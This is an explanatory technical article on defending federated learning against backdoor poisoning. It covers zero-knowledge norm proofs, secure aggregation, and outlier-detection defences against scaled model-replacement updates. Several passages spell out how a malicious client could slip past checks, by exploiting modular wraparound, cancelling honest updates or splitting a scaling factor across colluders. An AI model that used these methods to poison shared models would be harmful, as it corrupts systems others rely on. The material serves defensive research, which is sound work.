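The proof works with integers, so the client first multiplies its update by a fixed number and rounds the entries. For example, with a multiplier of 5, the update (0.6, −0.2, 0.4) becomes (3, −1, 2) and a norm bound of 1 becomes 5. Real systems use a much larger multiplier, such as 2¹⁵, so that rounding loses less precision. Rounding can push an update at the bound slightly over it, so *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has the client prove that the norm is close to a target value instead of exactly equal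 to it.

The update (3, −1, 2) has a squared norm of 9 + 1 + 4 = 14, and the squared bound is 25. The client has to show that the slack, 25 − 14 = 11, is not negative, without revealing the 14 or the 11. It can do this by showing that the slack is a sum of squares, since a negative number can't be. Lagrange proved in 1770 that four squares are enough for any non-negative integer. Here 11 = 9 + 1 + 1 + 0, so the client appends 3, 1, 1 and 0 to its update and proves that the longer vector (3, −1, 2, 3, 1, 1, 0) has a squared norm of exactly 25.

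If the client scales its update by 100, it becomes (300, −100, 200), with a squared norm of 140,000. The slack is then −139,975, and four squares cannot add up to a negative number. Even doubling the update fails, because the squared norm rises to 56.

The client can prove the equation with Bulletproofs, a proof system that works directly on commitments. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) describes how the client repeatedly folds the vector in half, combining the halves each time with a random number that it could not predict when it made its commitment. Each fold turns the equation into one about a vector half as long, so 20 folds reduce a vector with a million entries to a single entry. If the original equation was false, the final one is almost certainly false too. The client gets the random numbers by hashing its earlier messages, so it can send the whole proof at once. The proof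 contains only a few group elements per fold, and extra random masks keep it from revealing anything about the update.

### Squares that wrap around

The exponents in a commitment are numbers modulo q, the size of the group, so the equation above holds only modulo q. A cheating client could exploit this if q were small.

With q = 101, entries can range from −50 to 50. A client multiplies (3, −1, 2) by ten and gets (30, −10, 20), which has a squared norm of 1,400. The slack is 25 − 1,400 = −1,375, which is equivalent to 39 modulo 101. Since 39 = 6² + 1² + 1² + 1², the client appends 6, 1, 1 and 1. The squares now add up to 1,439 = 14 × 101 + 25, so the equation holds modulo 101 even though the update's norm is over seven times the bound.

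The client therefore also has to prove that every entry, including the four extra numbers, is small enough for the sum of squares to stay below q. This second proof can be very rough. In *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025), q has 253 bits, so the sum for an update with about 16,000 entries cannot wrap around if every entry is below roughly 2¹¹⁹, while honest entries are single digits.

A randomised test that takes little computation is enough for such a loose limit. The client multiplies each entry by −1, 0 or 1, chosen at random after it has committed, adds up the results, and reveals the sum plus random noise that hides it. If any entry is too large, the noisy sum stays within the permitted range at most half the time. With 128 such sums, such a client passes all of them with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸ per attempt. The test is too coarse to check the norm bound itself, because it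 can't distinguish values that differ by less than a factor of several hundred thousand.

### Linking the proof to the masked update

The protocol must also stop a client from committing to a small update, proving that it is small, and then sending the server a masked version of a large one. Making each client prove that it generated its masks correctly would take a lot of computation, so Lycklama and colleagues' RoFL checks only that the masks add up to the total that the server removes.

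A RoFL client sends two group elements, g^w · h^r and g^r, for each parameter w of its update, where r is the mask for w. The first is a commitment to w and also serves as the masked message, so the client can't send one value and prove something about another. When the server multiplies the first elements from all the clients, it gets a commitment to the sum of their updates. It learns the total mask in the usual way and can check it using the second elements. Removing the mask leaves g raised to the sum. The server can find this sum by searching because it is a small number, although recovering an exponent is infeasible in general. The search took 390 milliseconds for 262,000 parameters.

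ACORN clients send a masked update and a separate commitment to the whole vector. Each client proves that the two match, and the clients jointly prove that their masks add up correctly.

### What the proofs cost

In RoFL, the client commits to every parameter and proves that each one lies within a permitted range. To enforce a limit on the Euclidean norm, the client also commits to the square of every parameter and proves that the squares add up to no more than the square of the limit. For an update with 262,000 parameters, this took 157 seconds on a machine with 16 virtual processors and 514 seconds on one with two. The client uploaded 75 MB, 72 times the size of the plain update.

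ACORN's single commitment per vector removes most of that traffic. Bell and colleagues tested it on the same four models that Lycklama and colleagues used. The table gives the time per round, including local training, and the client's traffic compared with secure aggregation without proofs.

| Model | Parameters | RoFL: time | RoFL: traffic | ACORN: time | ACORN: traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
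| Handwritten digits | 19,000 | 131 s | 36× | 7 s | 1.05× |
| CIFAR-10, small | 62,000 | 280 s | 37× | 19 s | 1.02× |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 273,000 | 2,250 s | 36× | 100 s | 1.01× |
| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 5,623 s | 37× | 520 s | 1.01× |

The times are only roughly comparable because Lycklama and colleagues ran 48 clients on four large cloud machines and extrapolated the times for the two larger models, while Bell and colleagues measured one client's computation on a laptop. The traffic figures depend much less on the hardware. On the Shakespeare model, local training took 284 of ACORN's 520 seconds, so the cryptography nearly doubled the client's work.

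ACORN's computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. With 500 clients and 16-bit entries, a client running on a laptop needed 19 seconds for 65,536 entries and 296 seconds for a million. A Pixel 6 Pro phone took about three times as long. At that rate, ACORN would take about 13 minutes per round on the laptop and nearly 40 on the phone for the 2.7-million-parameter image classifier of Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

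Lycklama and colleagues trained fewer numbers by restricting the larger CIFAR-10 model to a random 40,000-dimensional subspace of its parameters. This cut the time per round from 2,250 to 208 seconds, but accuracy fell from 85% to 82%.

Lycklama and colleagues also tried checking only a random sample of entries, which the server picks after the client has committed to its update. This works when the limit applies to each entry, and it cut the client's time for 262,000 parameters from 154 to 9 seconds. They assumed that a successful attack must push at least 0.5% of the entries, or about 1,300, over the limit. Checking around 3,700 entries would then miss the attack once in 100 million times. If the attacker exceeded the limit in only ten entries, the same sample would catch it about 13% of the time, but they think such an attack would have to be incredibly sophisticated. Bell and colleagues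 reject the sampling in zPROBE, a similar system, because a large change to one or a few entries can corrupt a model. This concern is less serious for scaling, since multiplying a whole update enlarges all its entries.

Sampling can't replace the full proof for the Euclidean norm, because one unchecked entry could make the sum of squares wrap around. Limiting each entry doesn't bound the norm well either, because millions of small entries can add up to a large norm.

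### Other clients as checkers

EIFFeL, which Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues published in 2022, can enforce any rule that a program can check on a single update. Each client splits its update into random-looking shares and sends them to the other clients, who jointly check the rule without seeing the update. Clients don't need to trust the server with their data, but each has to help check all the others.

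A client's computation and traffic therefore grow in proportion to the length of the update and to the square of the number of clients. Bell and colleagues quote 94 MB per client for 100 clients and an update of 10,000 entries, compared with 47 KB for ACORN. For 1,000 clients and 262,144 entries, they extrapolate to 240 GB per client. The design might suit a small federation of hospitals training a small model, but it is unusable on phones.

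### Aborting a round or finishing it

When a norm proof fails, the server can identify the client that sent it. RoFL's server flags that client and discards its update. Inconsistent masks are harder to deal with because the server can detect only that the total is wrong. RoFL's server then abandons the round and starts again with other clients. ACORN-detect, the basic version of ACORN, aborts in both cases.

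Aborting a round keeps a scaled update out of the model, but it also lets malicious clients stop training. Suppose 0.01% of all phones are malicious and the server selects 6,500 per round, as Google did for its Japanese keyboard model. About 48% of rounds would then include at least one malicious phone, which could force an abort. Ma and colleagues also found that ACORN-detect, as published, could abort even when every client was honest, if some disconnected between two particular steps. Their fix adds a round of communication.

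ACORN-robust, the second version, finds the cheats and finishes the sum without them. Each pair of clients that shares a mask has to send the server matching commitments to it. If the commitments differ, the server can work out which client cheated, provided the other is honest. Two malicious clients could agree on a false mask, so clients must commit to their secrets before they learn whom they will be paired with. The server then removes cheats over several rounds of messages. With 1,000 clients, Ma and colleagues calculate that this takes 9 rounds of communication if 1% of clients are malicious and 13 if 10% are. (These are exchanges of messages within one round of training.)

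Armadillo needs only three, because its clients don't share masks. Each client encrypts its update with its own short key, in such a way that the sum of the keys decrypts the sum of the encrypted updates. It splits the key into shares for a committee of, for example, 512 clients. It also proves that its update is within the norm bound, that it encrypted the update correctly and that the shares match its key. A committee member who receives a wrong share can prove this to the server. The server then leaves out any cheating clients and adds up the encrypted updates of the rest. The committee adds up the key shares of those same clients, which lets the server decrypt the total.

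Using fewer rounds saves time because the server has to wait for slow phones in each round. In simulations with 1,000 clients, computing a sum took 37 to 55 seconds with Armadillo and at least 203 to 341 seconds with ACORN-robust. Armadillo's clients do about 1.6 times as much computation as ACORN-robust's. Bell and colleagues had not implemented ACORN-robust, so Ma and colleagues estimated its computation time by counting and timing the operations it would need.

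Armadillo's tests used updates of up to about 16,000 entries, too short for even the 19,000-parameter digit model in the table above. At that length, a client needed 15 seconds and uploaded 660 KB. With ACORN-detect, a client on a different laptop needed 4.4 seconds and uploaded 54 KB for the same number of entries. The Armadillo tests also limited each entry to a whole number between −6 and 6 so that the sum over as many as 5,000 clients could not overflow.

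ACORN-robust and Armadillo protect privacy only if the server follows the protocol. In ACORN-robust, the server recovers the masks of clients it has identified as cheats, so a dishonest server could accuse an honest client of cheating to read its update. RoFL and ACORN-detect are designed to protect privacy even against a dishonest server, but Ma and colleagues argue that the usual way of proving this doesn't work when clients must also prove things about their inputs.

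### Splitting updates between two servers

Checking takes much less computation if two organisations each run a server and don't share what they receive. Prio, which Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh introduced in 2017, works this way. The client splits each entry of its update into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, and sends one to each server. With arithmetic modulo 101, it could split the entry 3 into 67 and 37. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all the clients, and the two totals add up to the sum of the updates. The servers can also check a client's proof jointly without either seeing the update.

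Earlier ways of checking the norm in Prio required the client to split every bit of every entry separately, which made its messages at least 16 times as long. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) avoids this. The servers first check that the sum of squares is within the bound modulo q, which is about 2⁶⁴. An oversized update can pass this check only if its sum wraps around, which requires a squared norm of at least q and so a norm of at least 2³². With a bound of 2¹⁵, that norm is more than 130,000 times the bound. The servers can easily tell such an update from an honest one using random sums like those described earlier.

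For an update with a million entries, PINE added 0.49% to the 8 MB the client would send anyway. For an update with 10,000 entries, it added 22%. An older method by Talwar, one of PINE's designers, also had low overhead, but it could accept updates with 50 times the permitted norm. In the running example, where the bound is 3 and full replacement takes a norm of 200, an update of norm 150 could pass and move the model three quarters of the way to the attacker's.

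The two-server design requires clients to trust that the servers won't collude. *SCIF*, by Su, Bangalore and colleagues, adds that if a server is malicious, Prio and several related systems mainly protect privacy and don't guarantee that the inputs are valid. An attacker who controlled one of the servers might therefore get an oversized update accepted.

Opinions differ on how practical the arrangement is. Companies that use federated learning told Lycklama and colleagues that organisations have struggled to set it up, even with an outside non-profit as the second party. Rothblum and colleagues, who did at least part of their work at Apple, point out that Prio is already in use and is the basis of a draft internet standard. Some organisations have therefore found a second party, but they may not be using it to check the norms of model updates. Among single-server systems, the Gboard algorithm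 that Xu and colleagues published in the same year as ACORN still relies on the phone to do the clipping.

### Proofs that resist quantum computers

Pedersen commitments and Bulletproofs depend on exponents being hard to recover, but a large quantum computer could recover them. A client with such a computer could commit to one update and prove a norm bound for another. RoFL's commitments could also reveal the updates to someone who recorded the commitments and later used a quantum computer.

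Lattice cryptography relies on different mathematical problems, which researchers believe quantum computers can't solve efficiently. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system in which clients use lattice-based proofs to show that their masking keys are correct and their updates are within a norm bound. The system can also check an update's direction against a limit on cosine similarity, a measure of the angle between two vectors. Liu and colleagues write that their proofs are much more efficient than those of general-purpose systems such as Bulletproofs.

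Combining lattice encryption with Bulletproofs makes proofs take longer. When Lycklama and colleagues tried it on 8,192 entries, the proof took 16,896 seconds, compared with 5.5 seconds for RoFL's own method. The slowdown was much smaller in ACORN, where proofs for 65,536 entries took 26 seconds with lattice encryption and 19 without. Armadillo also combines the two, so its norm proofs would not be secure against a quantum computer either.

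### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that an update is small, not that the client trained it honestly. If an honest client sends the update (3, −1, 2), a malicious client can send (−3, 1, −2), which has the same norm and passes the same check but cancels the honest update. A client that trains on mislabelled pictures can also produce a valid proof if its update is an ordinary size, and 50 malicious clients can each do this in the same round. The attacker who slowly planted backdoors on rare inputs in the earlier experiments would have passed the norm check every time.

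The proof also has to cover the client's weight, or a client could still gain influence by overstating its number of examples. The server can give every client equal weight or apply the bound to the weighted update. If it bounds the weighted update, it also has to limit the number of examples a client can report, because it divides by the total, and an inflated total would shrink everyone's contribution.

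Enforcing the norm bound fixes the weakness in differentially private training described in the previous section, which is that malicious clients can skip clipping. If the server accepts only updates with valid norm proofs, and honest clients or the server add enough noise, there is a limit on how much any one client, even a malicious one, can change the probability of a backdoor.

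## How does outlier detection expose a scaled update?

Multiplying an update by 100 makes it 100 times as long but leaves its direction unchanged. A server that compares the lengths of updates, or the distances between them, can easily pick out a scaled update. A server that compares only directions misses the scaling, so it also has to shorten the updates it accepts. All the methods below assume that the server can read each client's update, which secure aggregation normally prevents.

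### What multiplication changes

If a client multiplies its update Δ by a factor s, the norm becomes s‖Δ‖. The update's Euclidean distance from the other updates grows too, almost in proportion to s once it is much longer than they are. Its cosine similarity to them stays the same. For two updates, cosine similarity is

cos(Δ₁, Δ₂) = (Δ₁ · Δ₂) / (‖Δ₁‖ ‖Δ₂‖)

where Δ₁ · Δ₂ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The result is 1 for updates that point the same way, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Multiplying Δ₁ by s multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the factor cancels. The sign of each entry stays the same as well.

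In the running example, 100 clients have equal weights, and the honest updates and the unscaled backdoor update all have a norm of 2. Suppose these updates are at right angles to one another and to the global model's parameter vector, which has a norm of 100.

| Statistic | Unscaled backdoor | Scaled by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the update | 2 | 200 |
| Distance from an honest update | 2.8 | 200 |
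| Cosine similarity to an honest update | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity between the client's whole model and the global model | 0.9998 | 0.45 |

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between each client's model and the previous global model revealed the scaling, but the similarity between clients' updates did not reveal the attacker. Honest updates were almost at right angles to one another, with a variance in similarity of only 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, and the backdoor update was almost at right angles to them too.

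This second comparison works because a client's model is the global model plus the update, so a longer update turns that sum further away from the global model. The paper's appendix says that scaling makes the similarity "greater", but by this geometry it falls. A fall also fits the paper's anomaly measure, which is 1 minus the similarity. In effect, the test compares the update's length with the global model's, so it becomes less sensitive as the global model's norm grows. If the global model in the example had a norm of 10,000, even the scaled update would leave the similarity at 0.9998.

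Scaling can also make the attacker's submitted model perform badly on the main task. The attacker scales its update so that averaging produces a working backdoored model, which leaves the submitted model far beyond that one. A server could test each submitted model and reject the inaccurate ones, but on image tasks many honest clients' models are inaccurate too.

### Comparing norms with the median

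The most direct test flags any update whose norm is much larger than the others. To set the threshold, the server needs a measure of spread that the attacker can't distort. One such measure is the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the distances between each update's norm and the median norm.

Suppose the honest norms in the running example have a median of 2 and a median absolute deviation of 0.3. If the server flags anything more than six deviations above the median, the threshold is 2 + 6 × 0.3 = 3.8. The scaled update has a norm of 200, which is 660 deviations above the median. The attacker can scale by at most 1.9 without being flagged, which moves the global model by 0.038, compared with 0.02 unscaled and 2 for full replacement.

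A test based on the mean and standard deviation would work much less well. For the five norms in the earlier example (1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 200), the median absolute deviation is 0.2, so the median test flags anything above 3.2. The standard deviation is 79, so a threshold six standard deviations above the mean would be over 500, and the scaled update would pass because it raises the threshold itself. No value among n can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean, so in a round of ten clients a rule of six standard deviations could never flag anyone.

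This test resembles the earlier norm bound of 1.5 times the median, but its threshold depends on how much the norms of honest updates vary. If the median absolute deviation were 1 instead of 0.3, the threshold would rise to 8, and the attacker could scale by 4.

*Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) uses a rule of six median absolute deviations in a defence called FeRA. FeRA's "norm-inflation filter" measures activations, the numbers a network computes internally, rather than the norm of the update. The server runs every client's model and the global model on 64 images of its own and records the activations in the layer just before the final classification. It subtracts the global model's activations from each client's and measures the variance of the differences across images, along the direction in which they vary most. It then divides this variance by the median for the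 round and flags clients whose ratio is too high.

If activations shifted in proportion to the update, scaling it by 10 would raise the ratio a hundredfold, because variance grows with the square of a change. The filter could therefore be more sensitive to scaling than a test of the norm. Real networks don't respond in exact proportion, but in the paper's measurements scaled updates had clearly higher ratios than honest ones.

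In FeRA, the server multiplies a flagged update by 0.1 and averages it with the rest instead of discarding it, so that an honest client flagged by mistake still contributes something. In the running example, this would cut the scaled update's norm from 200 to 20, and the global model would still move by 0.2. That is a tenth of what replacement needs, but nearly seven times what a norm bound of 3 would allow. Because the server shrinks flagged updates by a fixed ratio, not to a fixed norm, the attacker's influence still grows with the scaling factor. Clipping flagged updates to the median norm would remove this weakness.

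Most of the attacks that Obioma and colleagues tested do not depend on scaling. The clearest evidence for FeRA's norm-inflation filter comes from Anticipate, an attack in which malicious clients plan their updates around what other clients are likely to send. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and ten clients per round. FeRA's other filter, which looks for clients whose models behave in suspiciously uniform and similar ways, left backdoor accuracy at 95.5% when used alone. Adding the norm-inflation filter reduced it to 1.8%, a difference they attribute to Anticipate's reliance on enlarged updates. Main-task accuracy was 91% with both filters and 87% with no defence, which suggests that results varied by several points between runs, but the 94-point drop in backdoor accuracy is far too large to be chance.

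### Selecting updates that lie close together

Krum, the rule by Blanchard and colleagues that adopts a single client's update, measures distances between updates instead of their norms. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, write a client's score as

sₖ = Σ ‖Δⱼ − Δₖ‖²

where the sum covers the n − f − 2 updates closest to client k's. Here n is the number of clients in the round and f is the largest number that the server expects to be malicious. The server adopts the update with the lowest score.

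In the running example, with f = 1, each score is the sum of 97 squared distances. Two honest updates of norm 2 at right angles have a squared distance of 2² + 2² = 8, so an honest client scores 97 × 8 = 776. The scaled update's squared distance from each honest update is 200² + 2² = 40,004, so its score is about 3.9 million. It doesn't affect the honest scores, because every honest client has 98 honest neighbours and only the nearest 97 count.

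Even slight scaling is a disadvantage under Krum. Without scaling, the backdoor update would score 776, the same as the other updates, but at a factor of 1.1 it would score 857, the worst of the hundred. Krum therefore removes the benefit of scaling, but it doesn't distinguish an ordinary-sized backdoor update from an honest one.

Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, so it uses more of the honest clients' updates than Krum does. A scaled update still ranks last, and it stays out of the average as long as the server discards at least as many updates as there are malicious clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also object to Krum on privacy grounds, because the chosen client's model becomes the next global model. Everyone receives that model and can partly reconstruct the client's training data from it.

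### Averages that extreme values barely affect

A server can also keep every update and change how it combines them. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean sorts the values of each parameter, drops the k largest and k smallest, and averages the rest. According to Cao and colleagues, the trimmed mean is robust only if k is at least the number of malicious clients, so fewer than half of the clients in a round can be malicious.

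Suppose four honest clients send −0.2, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.2 for one parameter, and the attacker's trained update has +0.3.

| Rule | Attacker sends +0.3 | Attacker scales by 100 and sends +30 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.06 | 6.0 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

The attacker's value was already the largest, so making it larger changes neither the median nor the trimmed mean. If it had started in the middle, scaling would have pushed it to one end, and the median would have moved only as far as a neighbouring value from an honest client.

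Bagdasaryan and colleagues accept that the coordinate-wise median protects against model replacement, but they found that, with no attack, their word-prediction model's main-task accuracy was 16.2% with the median and 19.3% with averaging. The median discards most of what clients with unusual data contribute.

RFA, short for robust federated aggregation, uses the geometric median, which treats each update as a point in space instead of handling its parameters one by one. The geometric median is the point z that minimises

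Σ ‖z − Δₖ‖

This sum uses plain distances, whereas the ordinary mean minimises the sum of squared distances. An update twice as far away therefore pulls twice as hard on the mean, while every update pulls equally hard on the point that minimises the plain sum, however far away it is.

In the running example, the scaled update pulls on z with a strength of 1. If z moves a small distance x towards it, each of the 99 honest updates pulls back with a strength of about x/2, because those updates are about 2 away and mostly to the side. The forces balance when 99x/2 = 1, so x is about 0.02. An unscaled backdoor update would also move z by about 0.02, as it would under plain averaging, so multiplying it by 100 gives the attacker no advantage. The pulls of several malicious clients can still add up.

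### Clustering updates into groups

Auror, an early defence for distributed training, uses k-means to divide clients into two groups and treats the smaller group as malicious. K-means assigns each point to the group whose centre is nearest in Euclidean distance, so a single update of norm 200 among 99 of norm 2 would end up in a group by itself.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that Auror looks at clients' updates across many rounds and assumes that the attacker poisons the model in every round. Model replacement needs only one round, so a server that waits for a pattern may identify the attacker after the backdoor is in the model.

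Using a fixed number of groups causes other problems. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a round in which some malicious clients plant a backdoor while others send random models. Limited to two groups, k-means puts the backdoored models in the same group as the honest ones. When no client is malicious, a rule that always discards the smaller group removes honest models.

FLAME, the defence they propose, combines three steps:

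1. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of updates, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity. It feeds the distances to HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that works out the number of clusters from how densely the points are packed. FLAME requires a cluster to contain more than half the clients, so at most one can form, and the server discards everything outside it.
2. The server clips the remaining updates to the median norm of all the updates, including those it discarded.
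3. The server averages the clipped updates and adds random noise in proportion to the clipping bound, to weaken any backdoor that is left.

Clipping limits the effect of a scaled update that gets through the clustering. In the running example, the server would clip the update's norm from 200 to 2, and the update would then move the model by about 0.02 if few others had been discarded. The server sets the clipping bound to the median norm of all updates, including the discarded ones. If most clients are honest, the bound therefore stays within the range of honest norms even when the clustering removes many honest clients.

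Nguyen and colleagues consider it an advantage that scaling doesn't affect cosine distance, because the attacker cannot use an update's length to disguise its unusual direction. However, their pseudocode computes the distances between the clients' whole models, not their updates. By the calculation in the first table, two honest clients' models would be 0.0004 apart, while the scaled model would be about 0.55 from each of them, so the clustering would reject it before any clipping. Defences built from the text and from the pseudocode would therefore treat scaling differently, although clipping would protect both.

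Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on image classification, word prediction and the detection of attacks on household devices. They found that it removed backdoors effectively with a negligible loss of accuracy on the main task.

### Using a reference update from the server

All of these methods compare clients with one another, so they fail if most clients are malicious. FLTrust instead uses a reference update, Δ₀, that doesn't depend on the clients. The server's operator collects a small, clean training set, with fewer than 100 examples in the main experiments, and the server computes Δ₀ in each round by training on this set as a client would.

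Each client gets a trust score equal to its update's cosine similarity to Δ₀, or zero if the similarity is negative. The server then rescales every update to the norm of Δ₀ and takes an average weighted by trust:

w(t+1) = w(t) + η · Σ TSₖ · (‖Δ₀‖/‖Δₖ‖) · Δₖ / Σ TSₖ

where TSₖ is client k's trust score. Multiplying Δₖ by 100 also multiplies ‖Δₖ‖ by 100, so the scaling factor disappears from the formula. If Δ₀ has a norm of 2, the scaled update in the running example returns to a norm of 2. With an average trust score it would move the model by 0.02, and with a score of zero it would not move it at all.

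Unlike clipping, rescaling also lengthens short updates. The backdoor update for "pasta from Astoria", whose original norm is about 0.67, would become three times as long without any action by the attacker. Because FLTrust gives every update the same length, it relies on the trust score to limit those that point in the wrong direction.

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust against a backdoor attack that scales its updates and against untargeted attacks, which aim to ruin the model. On handwritten digits, the model misclassified 4% of ordinary test images under every attack, the same share as with plain averaging and no attack. A backdoor is designed to preserve accuracy on ordinary images, but they also found FLTrust secure against the scaled backdoor attack itself. The error was still 4% when 60% of clients were malicious and used an untargeted attack tailored to FLTrust. Median-based methods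 can't protect a model when that many clients are malicious.

The drawback is that the clean dataset has to resemble the clients' data reasonably well. The operator of a keyboard app or a hospital network may be using federated learning precisely because it has no such data.

### Looking for colluders and sudden changes

FoolsGold addresses a different threat, in which one attacker controls many fake clients that all pursue the same goal. Their updates tend to point in more similar directions than those of honest clients with varied data. The server compares clients' updates over time and gives less weight to clients whose updates closely resemble one another.

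A lone attacker's scaled update resembles no other client's. In the running example, it is at right angles to all the others, so FoolsGold would give it full weight, and the model would move the whole distance of 2. To stop it, the server would have to combine FoolsGold with a limit on update length. If two malicious clients sent the same scaled update, the similarity between their updates would be 1 whatever scaling factor they used, and FoolsGold would greatly reduce the weight of both.

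In FLDetector, published in 2022, the server predicts a client's next update from its previous one and from how the global model has changed in the meantime. It flags clients whose updates differ too much from the predictions over several rounds. If a client has been sending updates of norm 2 and suddenly sends one of norm 200, the prediction error is almost as large as the update itself.

Methods that compare a client's update with its earlier ones need clients that return often. Hospitals that take part in every round soon build up a history, but phones contributed to the Japanese keyboard model only a little over twice each on average. An attacker may contribute only once, leaving no earlier update to compare with.

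### Recent filters based on direction

Several recent defences focus on direction because many newer attacks keep their updates at a normal length. AlignIns (2025) checks the direction of each update and the signs of its largest entries. Scaling an update by a positive factor changes neither, so these checks produce the same result whether or not the update is scaled.

*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents FedDAB, which uses similar checks. One score is a client's average cosine similarity to the other clients. Another is the share of the largest entries in its update, normally the top 30%, whose signs agree with the majority of clients, taking the last few rounds into account. The server excludes clients whose scores lie at least one standard deviation from the median. FedDAB also changes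 how honest clients train so that their updates differ less in direction and length, which makes malicious updates easier to spot.

Zhang and colleagues state that these checks can't detect updates with abnormally large norms. The server therefore clips the updates it accepts to their median norm, as in FLAME, which would again reduce the scaled update from 200 to 2. Their experiments tested attacks with 20% to 70% of clients malicious but did not include model replacement, so the clipping argument is the only support for protection against it.

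They justify the focus on direction by arguing that norms become less informative as the model converges, because updates shrink and the gap between honest and malicious ones narrows. That may be true of attackers who train normally and don't scale. But model replacement, which works best late in training, probably becomes easier to detect by length as the model converges. The length of a fully scaled update depends on how far the attacker wants to move the model, and this distance need not shrink as honest updates do. If honest norms fell from 2 to 0.5 while the backdoor still required an update of 200, the scaled update would grow from 100 to 400 times the honest length.

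*FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes the emphasis on direction furthest. The server first normalises the updates, which removes differences in length. It then raises the size of each entry to a power greater than 1 and keeps the sign, which exaggerates the contrast between large and small entries. With a power of 2, entries of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, so the first is 81 times the second instead of 9 times. FAROS chooses a higher power when the updates point in similar directions, since a well-hidden backdoor may make only a small difference. Finally, the server picks a core group of clients with the most similar updates, averages those updates, and keeps the clients closest to that average.

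FAROS then averages the original updates of the clients it has kept, without shortening them. It therefore protects against scaling only if it rejects the malicious client because of its update's direction. If the server in the running example kept 50 of the 100 updates, including the scaled one, the model would move by 200/50 = 4, twice the distance needed for replacement. A clipping step would prevent this with little drawback.

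### Results against model replacement

Hu and colleagues directly compared several defences against model replacement. They simulated 200 clients with non-IID data, with 20 taking part in each round, and assumed that most clients in a round were honest. They took the attack settings from earlier work on Scope, a defence that FAROS builds on. Like FAROS, Scope normalises updates and exaggerates their entries, but it uses a fixed power and starts its cluster from a single update. "Weak DP" is clipping with a little noise, as Sun and colleagues proposed. Each cell gives backdoor accuracy, then main-task accuracy.

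| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 65.2% / 85.2% | 95.7% / 99.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 2.9% / 83.2% | 35.9% / 98.3% |
| Weak DP | 19.1% / 81.3% | 9.2% / 98.7% |
| Scope | 1.6% / 84.8% | 5.7% / 98.9% |
| FAROS | 0.5% / 85.1% | 1.8% / 98.5% |

All four defences weakened the attack considerably on both datasets. FAROS had the lowest backdoor accuracy, but its lead over Scope on CIFAR-10 is not reliable. When Hu and colleagues tested the parts of FAROS separately on CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy under model replacement was 0.71% with Scope and 0.65% with the full version of FAROS.

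The success of Scope and FAROS means that the malicious updates in these tests pointed in recognisably different directions from the honest ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found no such difference when they compared updates in pairs, but they did not exaggerate the larger entries first. The choice of backdoor may also matter, since an update's direction depends on what the attacker is teaching the model.

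Multi-Krum's 35.9% on handwritten digits is harder to explain, because its scoring rule should always rank a fully scaled update last. Several malicious clients may have been in the same round and divided the scaling factor among themselves, as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack. With 20 clients per round and plain averaging at η = 1, a lone attacker needs a factor of 20, but five attackers need only 4 each. Their updates would be much closer in length to the honest ones, and an unusually long honest update might then score worse than a malicious one.

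## When does outlier detection fail?

Outlier detection fails when the server can't tell malicious updates from honest ones, which can happen because honest clients hold unusual data, the attacker doesn't need a large update, or privacy noise hides the difference. A single, fully scaled update is still easy to spot, so most of the failures below involve attackers who control more clients or attack over more rounds.

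### Honest clients that look suspicious

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested how honest clients would fare if a server rejected inaccurate models. They trained a CIFAR-10 model for 100 more rounds after it had reached 91% accuracy, which should be the best time for such a check because clients' models become more like the global model as training converges. Even then, 28 of the 100 honest clients submitted a model with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes, at least once, though none did so every time. More clients submitted inaccurate models when the data was more uneven.

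With ten clients per round, each client took part about ten times. If the failures were spread evenly, a 3% failure rate per submission would be enough for 28% of clients to fail at least once. Banning a client after one failure would therefore remove far more updates than discarding only the failed ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write that even discarding the failed updates would have produced a poor global model, but they don't report how poor it would have been.

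Robust averages do similar harm, although they don't flag any clients. With no attack, the median reduced word-prediction accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%, a loss of about a sixth. *BackFed* reports the same comparison for an image classifier. Plain averaging reached 74.8% accuracy, norm clipping 73.3%, the trimmed mean 70.8%, the geometric median (RFA) 68.9%, Krum 68.2% and the coordinate-wise median 54.1%. Clipping probably lowers accuracy the least because it keeps part of every update. FoolsGold reached only 10.2%, perhaps because it penalised honest clients for sending similar updates.

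### False alarms and missed attacks

Every detector needs a threshold, and lowering it catches more scaled updates but also flags more honest ones. In the running example, a limit of six median absolute deviations flagged any norm above 3.8. A limit of three would flag any norm above 2.9 and reduce the largest unflagged scaling factor from 1.9 to 1.45. If honest norms followed a normal distribution, false alarms would rise from about one honest update in 40,000 to one in 46, or about two per round. Non-IID data usually produce more extreme norms than a normal distribution would, so false alarms would usually be more frequent at either limit.

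In a large deployment, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate raises mostly false alarms. If 0.01% of phones are malicious, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest phones would raise about 100 false alarms for every malicious phone it could catch. In a round of 6,500 phones, it would raise about 65 false alarms.

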